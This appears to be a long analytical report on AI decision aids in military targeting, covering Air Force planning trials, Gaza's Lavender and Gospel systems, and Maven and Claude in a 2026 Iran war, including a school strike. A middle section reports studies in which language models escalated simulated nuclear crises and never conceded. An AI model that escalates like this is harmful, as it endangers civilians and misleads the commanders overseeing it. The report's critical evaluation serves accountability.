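Henley doesn't say who judged whether a plan was viable, or by what criteria. Experts may disagree about a plan, and may be more lenient if they know it came from the software they are helping to develop. Judges should therefore not know whether a person or a machine wrote a plan, and two of them should score each plan separately so that the Air Force can see how often they disagree.

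The human score of 48 per cent is also puzzling. If the criteria were fair, trained battle managers, who are supposed to catch the software's mistakes, produced unworkable plans more than half the time. It may be easier to spot a flaw in someone else's plan than to write a good one in a hurry, but the two scores don't measure this. There is no figure for how many of the plans that crews approved with the software's help were viable.

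Crews came to trust the AI more as DASH 3 went on. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began as a sceptic, described some of the plans as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Starting from an incomplete plan is sensible when a crew has time to finish it, but with two minutes left, the crew may have to choose between an unfinished plan and no plan.

### Chaining the tools together

In May 2026 the Air Force combined all three functions in an experiment called MASH. One tool proposed actions, another matched them with weapons and a third built the plan. Captain Adam Sochia said his team used to need 50 minutes to an hour for one task but could complete five or six in that time with the software (DefenseScoop, *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was still under way.

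A chain of tools can be less reliable than any of its parts. If each of three tools is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the chain is right only 73 per cent of the time. Even if each tool is right 97 per cent of the time, the chain is right about 91 per cent of the time. Testers should therefore score the final plan and keep the intermediate results to find which tool caused a mistake.

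The crews in MASH also acted as expert evaluators and gave feedback to developers sitting behind them. The number and quality of plans rose in the second week, according to *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, EIN Presswire's copy of the official release. Such feedback is a good way to improve software, but the results are a poor measure of its performance because the developers could adapt their tools to those particular crews and problems. An independent test would use new crews and problems after the developers had stopped making changes.

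### Language models in simulated crises

Planning software can also use large language models, which researchers have tested in war games. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues gave five models control of simulated countries, and all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed from them in individual actions and could be more aggressive.

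Those models are now long out of date, so their rates of escalation are weak evidence about current ones. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2, in simulated nuclear crises. Each move had a score on an escalation ladder, where 450 was tactical use of nuclear weapons and 1,000 was strategic nuclear war. All the models made nuclear threats, but they differed widely in how readily they carried them out. Claude never went above 850. GPT-5.2 reached 1,000 twice, but only because a rule that simulated accidents raised the moves it had chosen, which were 950 in one case and 725 in the other.

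No model chose even a symbolic concession when it was losing. The paper suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than giving in, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. Models in a game may also play to win because nothing is at stake. The study does not show how often human leaders would have conceded in the same position.

An aid that rarely proposes backing down would be a problem even in ordinary planning, such as choosing a weapon to use against a truck, which is very different from a nuclear crisis. The commander chooses from the plans the aid shows. It would be reasonable to require every set of plans to include waiting or not attacking, with the likely consequences described as fully as those of the other plans.

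*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers proliferation and arms control as well as escalation. For decision aids, a more useful replication of Lamparth's experiment would give current models and serving officers the same tactical problem and have judges score the plans without knowing who wrote them.

The US Air Force also plans to use AI on both sides of its war games. Losey (2026) reports in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* that Eliahu Niewood, who heads the service's studies and analysis office, admitted that nobody really knows how to include the fog of war. He hopes that simulating commanders' personalities might help. Lamparth's team found that older models behaved much the same whether their simulated players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths, so the Air Force should check that new ones do better. It should also avoid testing an aid's plans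 only against an enemy played by the same model, because that enemy might overlook the same weaknesses as the planner.

### Invented facts and changes of wording

In an attack plan, a language model might list a tanker aircraft that isn't at the named base, or give one missile's range as another's. Ohlund reported that his team observed no such errors in DASH 3, but he warned that models without training in military jargon and acronyms might still make them. The strength of this result depends on how many statements the team checked against records.

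Many invented facts are easy to catch if the aid has to link each factual claim to a database entry. If a plan relies on a tanker at a base, for example, a conventional program can check the entry and reject the plan if the base has none. This check does not work for claims that have no entry, such as a prediction that the enemy will retreat.

Aryan Shrivastava and colleagues found in 2024 that rephrasing a question without changing its meaning could alter a model's advice in a military crisis. For most of the models they tested, rephrasing could alter the advice more than the models' built-in randomness did. Two officers who have read the same report might describe a convoy differently, one typing "the convoy is probably military" and the other "the convoy may include civilians". These sentences differ in emphasis, so some difference in the advice may be justified, but the choice of target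 should not depend on an officer's writing style.

Buyers can repeat this test on a current model. They could have 20 officers describe the same situation in their own words, and require the aid to give the same recommendation, whether a particular target or no attack, for at least 19 of the descriptions. They would need to repeat this for many situations, including some where the right answer is not to attack. Otherwise an aid could pass by always giving the same bad advice.

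### Why a plan is harder to check than a label

Investigators can often find out whether the label "hostile" was right, but a plan depends on assumptions about fuel, weather, timing, weapons and the enemy, and one false assumption may be enough to ruin it. If a plan rests on 20 independent assumptions and each is 99 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all are true is only 82 per cent.

The outcome of a plan is also weaker evidence of its quality, because it can depend on luck or enemy mistakes. Nobody finds out what would have happened under the plans the commander rejected. Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that few tactical or operational models have been adequately validated, other than those based on physics. A program can calculate a missile's path from physical laws and abundant measurements, but it has no comparable basis for predicting how an enemy battalion will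 react. An aid's estimate that a plan has an 80 per cent chance of success therefore deserves much more suspicion than its estimate of how much fuel the plan needs.

The number of plans makes checking harder still. In DASH 2, two companies' systems each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent two minutes on each would need ten hours to check the solutions to a single problem. In practice, she will look at only the few that the software ranks highest.

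Ranking can bring bad plans to the top. Suppose 300 plans use different routes, and the software underestimates the fuel needed for one of them. That route will look better than it is, so the software may rank it first. Even if most of the 300 plans are viable, the top one may not be. Testers should therefore measure the quality of the plans that crews see, especially the top one.

### Which safeguards have been tested

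The DASH and West Point experiments measured performance but did not compare safeguards. In the West Point study, all participants judged the aircraft before seeing any advice. The study cannot show whether judging first helps, because no group saw the advice immediately.

Some evidence comes from a 2021 study outside the military, in which Zana Buçinca and two colleagues asked people to replace ingredients in meals with the help of an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing the advice and an explanation, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

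| Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Record the person's own judgment first | Tested in the meal experiment, with no comparison group at West Point |
| Set a minimum review time | The meal experiment tested a delay before the advice, but not a minimum time for studying it |
| Show evidence against the recommendation | Proposed; neither the DASH nor the West Point experiments compared it with an ordinary display |
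| Check feasibility automatically | DASH 2 gives an estimate of the benefit from correcting one algorithm, but no trial of a separate check |
| Always include the option of not attacking | Proposed, on the basis of the simulated nuclear crises |

Recording the person's judgment first is the best supported of these, and it is easy to check. The aid would hide its label until the officer had entered her own, then save both. The saved answers would also show how often she changed a right answer to a wrong one. This step adds a delay, and a crew with ten seconds may not have time for it. People may also cling to their first answer and reject good advice, so a trial has to count those errors as well as the right answers changed to wrong ones.

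The officer could first record the conditions that any acceptable plan must meet, such as the latest time of attack, the minimum fuel reserve and the buildings to avoid. The aid would then have to show how each of its plans meets these conditions. Having the officer write a complete alternative plan first would defeat the purpose of the aid.

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which favours designs that make people verify the advice themselves. Simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A paragraph on why a vehicle looks like a rocket launcher could therefore add to that trust. Showing the clearest image that does not fit the label, or the assumption most likely to make a plan fail, would be more useful. Designers still have to test this, since a long list of doubts could lead crews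 to ignore good advice.

The case for automatic feasibility checks is clearest for attack plans, because computers are good at the arithmetic that tired people get wrong. A separate program would check fuel, range, weapon stocks and whether each sensor works in the forecast weather. If 30 of 100 plans are unworkable and the program removes 20 that share one detectable fault, the unworkable share falls from 30 per cent to 12.5 per cent (10 of 80). The remaining faults are likely to be the hardest for people to spot too. The checker should take its data from a separate source where possible, because a wrong fuel figure in a table shared with the planning program would get past both.

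A minimum review time would rule out approvals within seconds, such as those early reports described in Gaza, but an officer can still wait for the timer to run out without reviewing anything. The minimum should come from trials that measure how long trained crews need to find, say, nine in ten planted faults. If combat does not allow that time, the force cannot count the officer's approval as an effective check and has to rely on other safeguards.

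Testing any of these on realistic aids would take many people. Suppose that crews follow 8 per cent of wrong recommendations, and a safeguard is supposed to halve that. An experiment would need about 550 wrong recommendations with the safeguard and 550 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If one recommendation in 20 is wrong and each crew handles 100, each group would need 110 crews, or more if a crew's mistakes tend to repeat. Examiners could plant extra errors to reduce the number of crews, but crews who notice that the aid has become unreliable will check it more carefully than they would in war. One compromise is to let crews train with the accurate aid for several weeks and plant the errors only at the end.

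## The Lavender and Gospel systems in Gaza

The best-known reports of officers approving a machine's targets within seconds come from Israel's war in Gaza. The war began after Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, led an attack on 7 October 2023 that killed about 1,200 people in Israel. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) has a tool called the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) that recommends buildings and equipment as targets, and another called Lavender that lists people linked to Hamas or to a smaller group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The IDF confirms that both exist but denies most of what its officers have told reporters about how the tools were used.

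### Where the accounts come from

Most of the detail about Lavender and Gospel comes from two investigations by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, and its Hebrew sister site Local Call. *'A mass assassination factory'*, published in November 2023, is based on interviews with seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) is based on interviews with six intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets during the war. All the sources are anonymous.

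Later coverage provides less independent confirmation than the number of reports suggests. Fortune (2024) notes that +972 shared the six officers' accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's report relies on the same witnesses. UPI (2024) covered the army's response to that report. Public statements by Israeli commanders are better independent evidence because the commanders had no part in the investigations.

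According to the IDF (2024), the Gospel combines data from separate sources and suggests objects that an analyst should examine for a military link. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the army's target machine produced 100 new targets a day during the fighting in May 2021, whereas analysts had once produced about 50 a year. After that war, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America reported that the system had data on targets but not on non-targets, because the army had discarded the cases that analysts rejected. Software trained without such cases has little basis for recognising a harmless building.

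According to the officers, Lavender learned the characteristics of known militants and then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how closely they matched. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, doesn't name Lavender but gives examples of features that such a machine could use, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. If Lavender used these features, the war would have made civilians look more suspicious, since 1.7 million people had to leave their homes.

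### From a score to a strike

People who scored above a threshold became potential targets. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said the army lowered the threshold on days when it ran short of targets, and that the list reached 37,000 people at its peak. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found that it had correctly linked 90 per cent of them to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the list without examining the intelligence behind each name.

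B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, checking only that the person was male, usually by the voice. The army assumed that a woman on the list must be a mistake because the armed groups had no female fighters. This check cannot catch a wrongly listed man, so it misses what B. called the most common error, in which a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man.

A tracking program called "Where's Daddy?" then alerted an officer when a listed person entered his family's home. One source said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Two sources said officers could accept the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for a junior militant. B. said this limit fell to five after the first week and later rose again. The limit exceeded 100 for some senior commanders. General Peter Gersten said the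 limit for a low-level commander in the American campaign against Islamic State was typically zero.

Such a limit restrains an attack only if the army knows how many people are in the house. One officer told +972 Magazine that the army knew exactly how many civilians an attack on each home would kill, while another, B., said that in the first week nobody could really tell who was at home.

Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four of the army's digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. One used phone locations to estimate how many civilians remained in each of 620 blocks. If those blocks covered all 2.3 million residents, the average block held about 3,700 people, so an estimate for a block could not show who was in a particular house. A family could also be counted as having left when their phone battery had died. A house with five people on file may be sheltering 15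 because displaced relatives have moved in.

The IDF disputes nearly every part of this account. Its replies below come from its 2024 article, last updated in October 2026, and its statement to the Guardian. The AI Incident Database's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) reproduces the statement.

| Step | Unnamed officers | IDF |
|---|---|---|
| Role of Lavender | Scores people and supplies potential targets | A database that cross-references intelligence, not a list of people to attack |
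| Review of each name | About 20 seconds, to check that the person is male | An analyst examines the evidence independently, and an intelligence officer approves |
| Expected civilian deaths | One limit for all junior militants | A separate assessment for each strike |
| Choice of bomb | Unguided bombs for junior militants, to save expensive ones | A munition suited to the target and its surroundings; most are precision-guided |
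| Decision to attack | Follows from the list, the voice check and the civilian limit | An operational commander weighs military, legal and humanitarian factors |

### What "90 per cent accurate" could mean

If staff drew their sample from people already on the list, as Abraham's sources say, 90 per cent is the system's precision, meaning the share of listed people who belong there. A list of 37,000 would then contain about 3,700 errors. If the sample had 300 people and 270 were correctly listed, the 95 per cent confidence interval for precision would run from about 86 to 93 per cent, or roughly 2,600 to 5,100 people wrongly listed. Nobody has published how many of these people the army attacked.

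The same phrase could also describe a system that errs on 10 per cent of everyone it screens. Suppose it screens 10,000 people, of whom 2 per cent are fighters. It flags 180 of the 200 fighters, but also 980 of the 9,800 others:

180 / (180 + 980) = 0.16

In this illustration, only about 16 per cent of the people the system flags are fighters. The numbers don't fit Lavender as the officers describe it, because at the assumed error rate, screening 2.3 million people would wrongly flag about 225,000, six times as many as are on the longest reported list.

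The precision reading fits better, but it may still overstate the system's accuracy. The sample tested the threshold in force that day, and a lower threshold adds people who resemble known militants less. Suppose the system correctly identified 90 per cent of the 10,000 highest-scoring people, but only 70 per cent of the next 27,000. The full list would contain 9,100 errors, about a quarter of the names.

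The size of the list is another reason for doubt. At 90 per cent precision, it would have held 33,300 correct names, but +972 Magazine reported an Israeli estimate of about 30,000 Hamas members in Gaza. Islamic Jihad's fighters could make up the difference, but only if Lavender had missed almost no one in either group. More probably, the longest version of the list was less accurate than the sample, or people outside the armed wings were counted as correct.

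The second possibility matters because the staff reportedly checked for affiliation with Hamas, which also employed Gaza's police officers and civil servants. A source who worked with the system's data team said that Lavender's training data included civil defence workers labelled as Hamas operatives. B. said that when the army defined an operative broadly, the machine produced "all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers". A reviewer using the same broad definition would have counted some of these identifications as correct, although many of the people were civilians.

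A requirement for such a system should specify a minimum precision in identifying a defined group, such as members of the armed wing, at the threshold in use. It should also set a maximum rate of wrongly flagged civilians, with separate figures for those who resemble militants in the data, such as police officers, relatives and people with the same name. It should cover the share of fighters missed as well, since they can still attack. Testers should measure all of these using intelligence that the software did not use, and repeat the measurements whenever the threshold changes.

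A strike can miss its intended target even when the name is correct. If 90 per cent of names are correct, 95 per cent of the tracked phones still belong to the people named, and 90 per cent of the targets are still at home when the bomb lands, only 77 per cent of strikes will hit the intended fighter, assuming the errors are independent. Abraham reports several cases in which the target was not in the house. The contract should also limit the error rate for the whole sequence.

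### Deaths that a perfect list would not prevent

Officer A., another of Abraham's sources, gave the example of one Hamas member at home with ten civilians. The table applies that example to 1,000 strikes and assumes everyone in the house dies. In the first and third rows, one in ten of the listed men is a civilian.

| List and policy | Strikes | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed list, ten other people in each house | 1,000 | 10,100 |
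| Perfect list, ten other people in each house | 900 | 9,000 |
| Flawed list, attacks with one bystander each | 1,000 | 1,100 |

A perfect list would prevent 11 per cent of these deaths, while attacking the men away from their families would prevent 89 per cent. The second option would let some fighters escape, and they could kill Israelis. The commander has to weigh that risk, however accurate the classifier is.

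According to the officers, human choices determined most of this harm. Before the war, the army had attacked only senior commanders in their homes. It then made every member of Hamas's armed wing a potential target, bombed many of them at home and set how many civilians could be killed with them.

The army also chose targets for which a militant's identity hardly mattered. According to IDF figures, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets in the first five days were "power targets", a category that includes residential towers and public buildings. Sources told +972 Magazine that the purpose was to pressure civilian society, while the air force's chief of staff said every attack had a legitimate military target.

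Devitt (2022) uses the political scientist Neta Crawford's distinction between genuine accidents, systemic harm produced by an organisation's routines, and the foreseeable results of its rules of engagement. Under this distinction, bombing the wrong man because a militant lent him a phone might be an accident the first time. If it happened often, as B. said, and the army kept the same check, the harm became systemic. Deaths within the permitted 15 or 20 were a foreseeable result of the rules.

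Setting the threshold is a policy choice that also affects error, because a commander who lowers it to get more targets chooses to accept more mistakes. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says this is arguably where human involvement matters most. A force should require a named senior commander to set the threshold and the civilian limit in writing, with reasons, and should forbid officers to change either to meet a quota. Inspectors could check this by comparing each change with the number of targets available that day.

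Software can make a permissive targeting policy deadlier by removing the limit that staff shortages used to place on it. The IDF reported attacking 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, or about 430 a day, compared with about 136 a day in 2021. The figures don't show how many of these targets came from AI. In a Washington Post report reprinted by the NZ Herald, the researcher Steven Feldstein argued that faster targeting, doubtful accuracy and a greater tolerance for civilian deaths together produce a higher death toll.

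Some critics think the harm was part of the design. Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, interviewed in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), argue that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. Ben Daniel contends in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. That charge concerns what commanders intended and knew, so error rates cannot settle it.

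### Did officers verify the targets?

The IDF defends the tools by saying they only speed up intelligence work that people then verify. It says an analyst must examine the basis for each suggestion and may not rely on either tool alone to identify a target. The IDF told the Washington Post that, if anything, the tools had reduced collateral damage and made the process more accurate.

Such software can plausibly do this. An analyst who sees immediately that a phone has a new user can remove a name that a slower search would have left on the list. B. gave another argument for the machine, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

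The anonymous accounts also leave the timing unclear. A source called E. said mass attacks on junior militants took place only in the first week or two of the war. Other sources said the army decided to adopt Lavender's list about two weeks into the war, and one said tracking expanded to everyone on the list a few weeks later. If E. is right, many of the attacks on junior militants happened before the army relied heavily on the list.

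However, the IDF's evidence is mainly its procedures, which set out what analysts were supposed to do. Its article omits how long they spent on each name and what share of names they rejected. Some of its denials also conflict with earlier statements. In April 2024 the IDF denied using AI that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". But Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a system that rated people by their likeness to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people made the final decisions. He did not call the system Lavender, so he may have meant a different one.

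The IDF also changed its description of the Gospel. In November 2023 it said that it used "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", and OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported the military's claim that AI selected many targets in real time. By 2024 the IDF insisted that the tools could not select or generate targets on their own. The statements are compatible if "produce" meant "propose", but then human control over target selection depended on how carefully an analyst reviewed each proposal.

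A proper review may have been possible. Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At 30 minutes each, it takes 18,500 hours, which 100 analysts working ten hours a day could finish in less than three weeks. Kochavi said that the army's targeting division had hundreds of staff. If the officers' account is accurate, the army could have checked the names more thoroughly by attacking more slowly.

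Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) tries to reconcile the two accounts. Both could be partly accurate if the written procedure required an independent examination and units under pressure counted a voice check as that examination. On the targeting of junior militants in the first weeks of the war, the officers' testimony is stronger evidence than the IDF's general denials because it is specific, several sources agree on the main points, and some of them admit taking part. The testimony is much weaker evidence about the Gospel, later stages of the war, or attacks on senior commanders, for whom one source thought a full check worthwhile.

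Review logs could largely settle the dispute, because they would show which intelligence an analyst opened for each name, for how long, and how many names the analyst rejected. If one name in ten is wrong, analysts who catch most of the errors should reject nearly one in ten. A rejection rate close to zero would mean that analysts were approving names without checking them or that the list was far more accurate than the army's own sample suggested. Inspectors could find out which by adding the names of known civilian men to a training copy of the list and checking whether analysts reject them.

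## The Maven Smart System and the 2026 Iran war

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main software for proposing targets. It combines intelligence from many sources, helps staff choose targets and passes them to commanders for approval. US forces used it in the 2026 war with Iran, when they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They hit a primary school that day, according to the military's own preliminary findings.

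### From finding objects to proposing targets

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 as an image recognition programme. Its software searched satellite pictures, video and radar data for objects, according to *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) by Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths in war. Google was an early contractor but left in 2018 after its staff protested. Palantir, an American data analytics company, took over the work.

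Even software that only detects objects can lead to an attack. During a 2019 strike at Barisha, Syria, Maven flagged a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in an attack, according to the newsletter Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026).

The Maven Smart System added later steps of the engagement chain. Palantir built it on Gotham, a platform that police forces and companies also use, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The system takes in drone, radar, satellite and text feeds and marks possible military targets. It can then move a possible target into a "workflow" in the same program, where staff plan the strike and military leaders consider it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated this in a March 2026 video. Lyngaas quotes him in *The Pentagon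 keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* as saying staff used to need eight or nine systems and moved the detections by hand. A single system avoids copying errors but also removes hand-overs where someone in another office might have noticed a mistake.

Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, works alongside this software, and accounts of its role differ. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps to identify points of interest. Lyngaas's sources said it sifted data to flag potential targets for commanders. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, writes that it ranks targets, and The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war.

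These accounts may describe the same activity. A model that ranks "points of interest" does not formally create targets, but it determines which places officers look at first. The Pentagon's operational testing manual excludes generative AI for now, so its rules do not clearly cover this use. US forces reportedly kept using Claude in Iran while the Pentagon was in dispute with Anthropic over limits on the model's use.

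Use of Maven is also spreading. In 2026 the deputy secretary of defense told Pentagon leaders that Maven would become a program of record, which secures its use across the military. NATO's operational command uses it too, and Poland signed a five-year contract worth about $300 million in November 2026, according to Banner and Backbone.

### Speed, staffing and accuracy

Vice Admiral Whitworth, who then headed the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that a 20-person targeting team using Maven had outperformed the 2,000-person cell for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He also said that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets on the battlefield". If 20 people divided the work of checking every decision at that rate, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

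General Michael Kurilla, who commanded US forces in the Middle East until 2025, said his command built a system that could attack more than 1,000 targets a day. Semafor reports that planning which took hours or days now takes minutes. Neither figure measures mistakes. Some of the 2,000 people in the older cell would have had time to question a doubtful target, though many may have done clerical work that nobody needs to replace.

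The published accuracy figures are old. Livingstone cites about 60 per cent, and Airwars reports that accuracy could fall below 30 per cent in deserts where the weather changes the landscape. Snow, dense foliage and decoys also hampered the basic version that Ukrainian forces received in 2022. The software has changed since then, and the main public accounts of the Iran war give no newer figure.

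A new figure would have to specify the task, because recognising a tank in a photograph is different from establishing what people use a building for. Software could outline every building in a town correctly and still have an old record that lists a school as a barracks.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, according to officials Bloomberg interviewed about the Pentagon's internal investigation. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* relays their account. In March, a US official had confirmed to The Washington Post (2026) that the initial inquiry pointed to an American strike.

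The Pentagon had still not released its report in October. Officials said the investigation had been nearly complete for several months, but advisers to Hegseth planned to withhold the report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Most of what follows therefore comes from unnamed officials.

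Air Force Times reports that the school stood less than 100 yards (91 metres) from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. According to Just Security, the school also had a painted sports field, blue and pink walls, and an online presence going back years. Publicly available satellite images showed that the building was in civilian use.

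The Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as part of the base. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign, used that outdated information to create the strike coordinates, according to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. An analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* adds that staff reviewed the building again in later years without updating that database.

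The targeting software also contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that officials ignored the alerts for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Bloomberg's sources said that the order for an overwhelming opening assault had left less time to finalise targets, and that the Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection staff.

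Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concludes that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks at Minab and a second site. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports that the United States denies this.

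The death toll remains uncertain. According to KSL, Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children and 14 teachers were killed. Among other accounts from March, The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) gave 165 dead, including 110 schoolgirls, and Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* gave at least 175 dead. By October, The Straits Times gave more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. Some reports count only children and others count everyone, but that does not explain the whole difference.

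### What is known about AI's part

Bloomberg's sources said some CENTCOM staff relied too heavily on AI, particularly Maven, because they expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Zee News also reports no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided on its own to attack the school. Semafor's sources blamed people, not AI.

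The public record does not show whether Maven or Claude proposed the school as a target, moved it up a list, or only displayed an entry that planners had kept for years. It also does not show what the approving officer saw. If the software proposed the school, its developers need to find out why. If it only displayed the entry, a better model would have helped only by checking the entry against other evidence.

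The claim that staff expected Maven to catch old data seems to conflict with the claim that officials ignored warnings about old data. The warnings may have come from a different program, or the people who saw them may not have been those who trusted Maven. There may also have been too many warnings to investigate. If 400 of 1,000 targets have warnings about old data and the attack starts tomorrow, staff may only be able to keep to the schedule by dismissing every warning.

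The Minab strike also partly supports using more software, because a connection between the two databases could have brought the analyst's note to the planners in 2026. After the strike, Palantir built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag reasons to disqualify it. How much these tools help depends on whether analysts keep checking targets themselves. Suppose analysts catch 90 of 100 outdated entries by hand, and a tool catches 80. If the analysts stop checking because they trust the tool, 20 outdated entries get through instead of 10. If both check and their errors are independent, only two get through.

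In September 2026, three senators asked for an investigation of Minab and of a second incident, an operation at sea that the military called off. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that Special Operations Command Pacific had allegedly distributed intelligence containing false AI-generated information. The senators relied on press reports, and the material they released does not independently establish either AI failure. If the reports are right, the two errors need different checks. The Minab school's military label had once been correct, so checking the label's date could have caught the error. Invented information may have a current date, so catching it requires a link to the original source.

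### The 2024 strike in Iraq

On the night of 2 February 2024, the US struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack killed three Americans at a base in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, CENTCOM's chief technology officer, said that month that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. One strike hit a parked car in the Iraqi city of al-Qaim and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The Pentagon later accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent his family a letter of condolence.

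Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had contributed to the error. A CENTCOM spokesperson first replied that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said, "We have no way of knowing whether this strike is one of the 85" that Moore had described. The second answer undermines the first, because if CENTCOM could not tell whether the strike was on the list of AI-assisted targets, its investigation could hardly rule out AI involvement. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the US military's civilian harm assessments and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target.

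To answer the question, investigators would need a log that links the strike to the data, the software's recommendation and any change a person made. The entries below are invented.

| Step | What the log should record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Source and date of each piece of evidence | "Barracks" label from 2014, satellite image from May 2025 |
| Recommendation | Program, version, output and any warnings | Version 6.2 ranks the building 41st of 900 and warns that the label is old |
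| Human change | Who changed or overrode what, and why | An analyst moves the aim point by 30 metres, and an officer dismisses the warning |
| Approval | Who approved, what the screen showed and for how long | A colonel approves after four minutes without opening the image |
| Strike | Weapon, time and point of impact | One missile at 10:40, which hits the north wing |

Every row needs the same target number, or investigators will have no way to match the five records. The log must also show when nobody used AI, because a blank could mean either that analysts found the target themselves or that the software's output went unrecorded.

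The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency created a standard notice for intelligence products made with AI, but such labels are not enough because they can disappear when an analyst retypes the result in another report. Agencies already have a basis for keeping fuller records. The US National Archives tells them to keep records of their AI use and its results when they rely on them in decisions, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*.

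With such logs, analysts could also check whether AI prevents harm. Shabibi (2026) argues in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that no evidence shows Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Maven arrived in Somalia in December 2017. Airwars recorded 64 apparent US strikes there in the two years before and 153 in the two years after, according to Banner and Backbone. Documented civilian deaths rose from at least 25 to at least 79, or from about 3.9 to 5.2 per ten strikes. But in the same period the US loosened its targeting rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Without a record of which strikes used Maven, nobody can separate its effect from the effects of these changes, which also weakens any claim that Maven has saved civilians.

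### The inspector general's review

In 2022 the Pentagon began a programme to reduce civilian harm, with 11 objectives and 133 actions. It called for real-time mapping of where civilians were and deeper analysis of the risks before an attack, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). In a report dated 13 May 2026, the Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) found that the Pentagon had not fully met any of the objectives by the end of September 2025.

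Some of the problems predated the current leadership. Fifteen parts of the department struggled to hire qualified staff, and the steering committee did not decide who was primarily responsible for each action until December 2024. Even so, by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four. That month, two senior officials proposed major changes to the programme. Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but the department had already stopped funding a data platform for civilian harm, ended the committee's meetings and lost or reassigned many of the staff.

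The Inspector General warned that the Pentagon might fail to comply with its own civilian harm policy, which federal law requires. The under secretary for policy rejected the need for a plan to ensure compliance, and all the recommendations remained unresolved.

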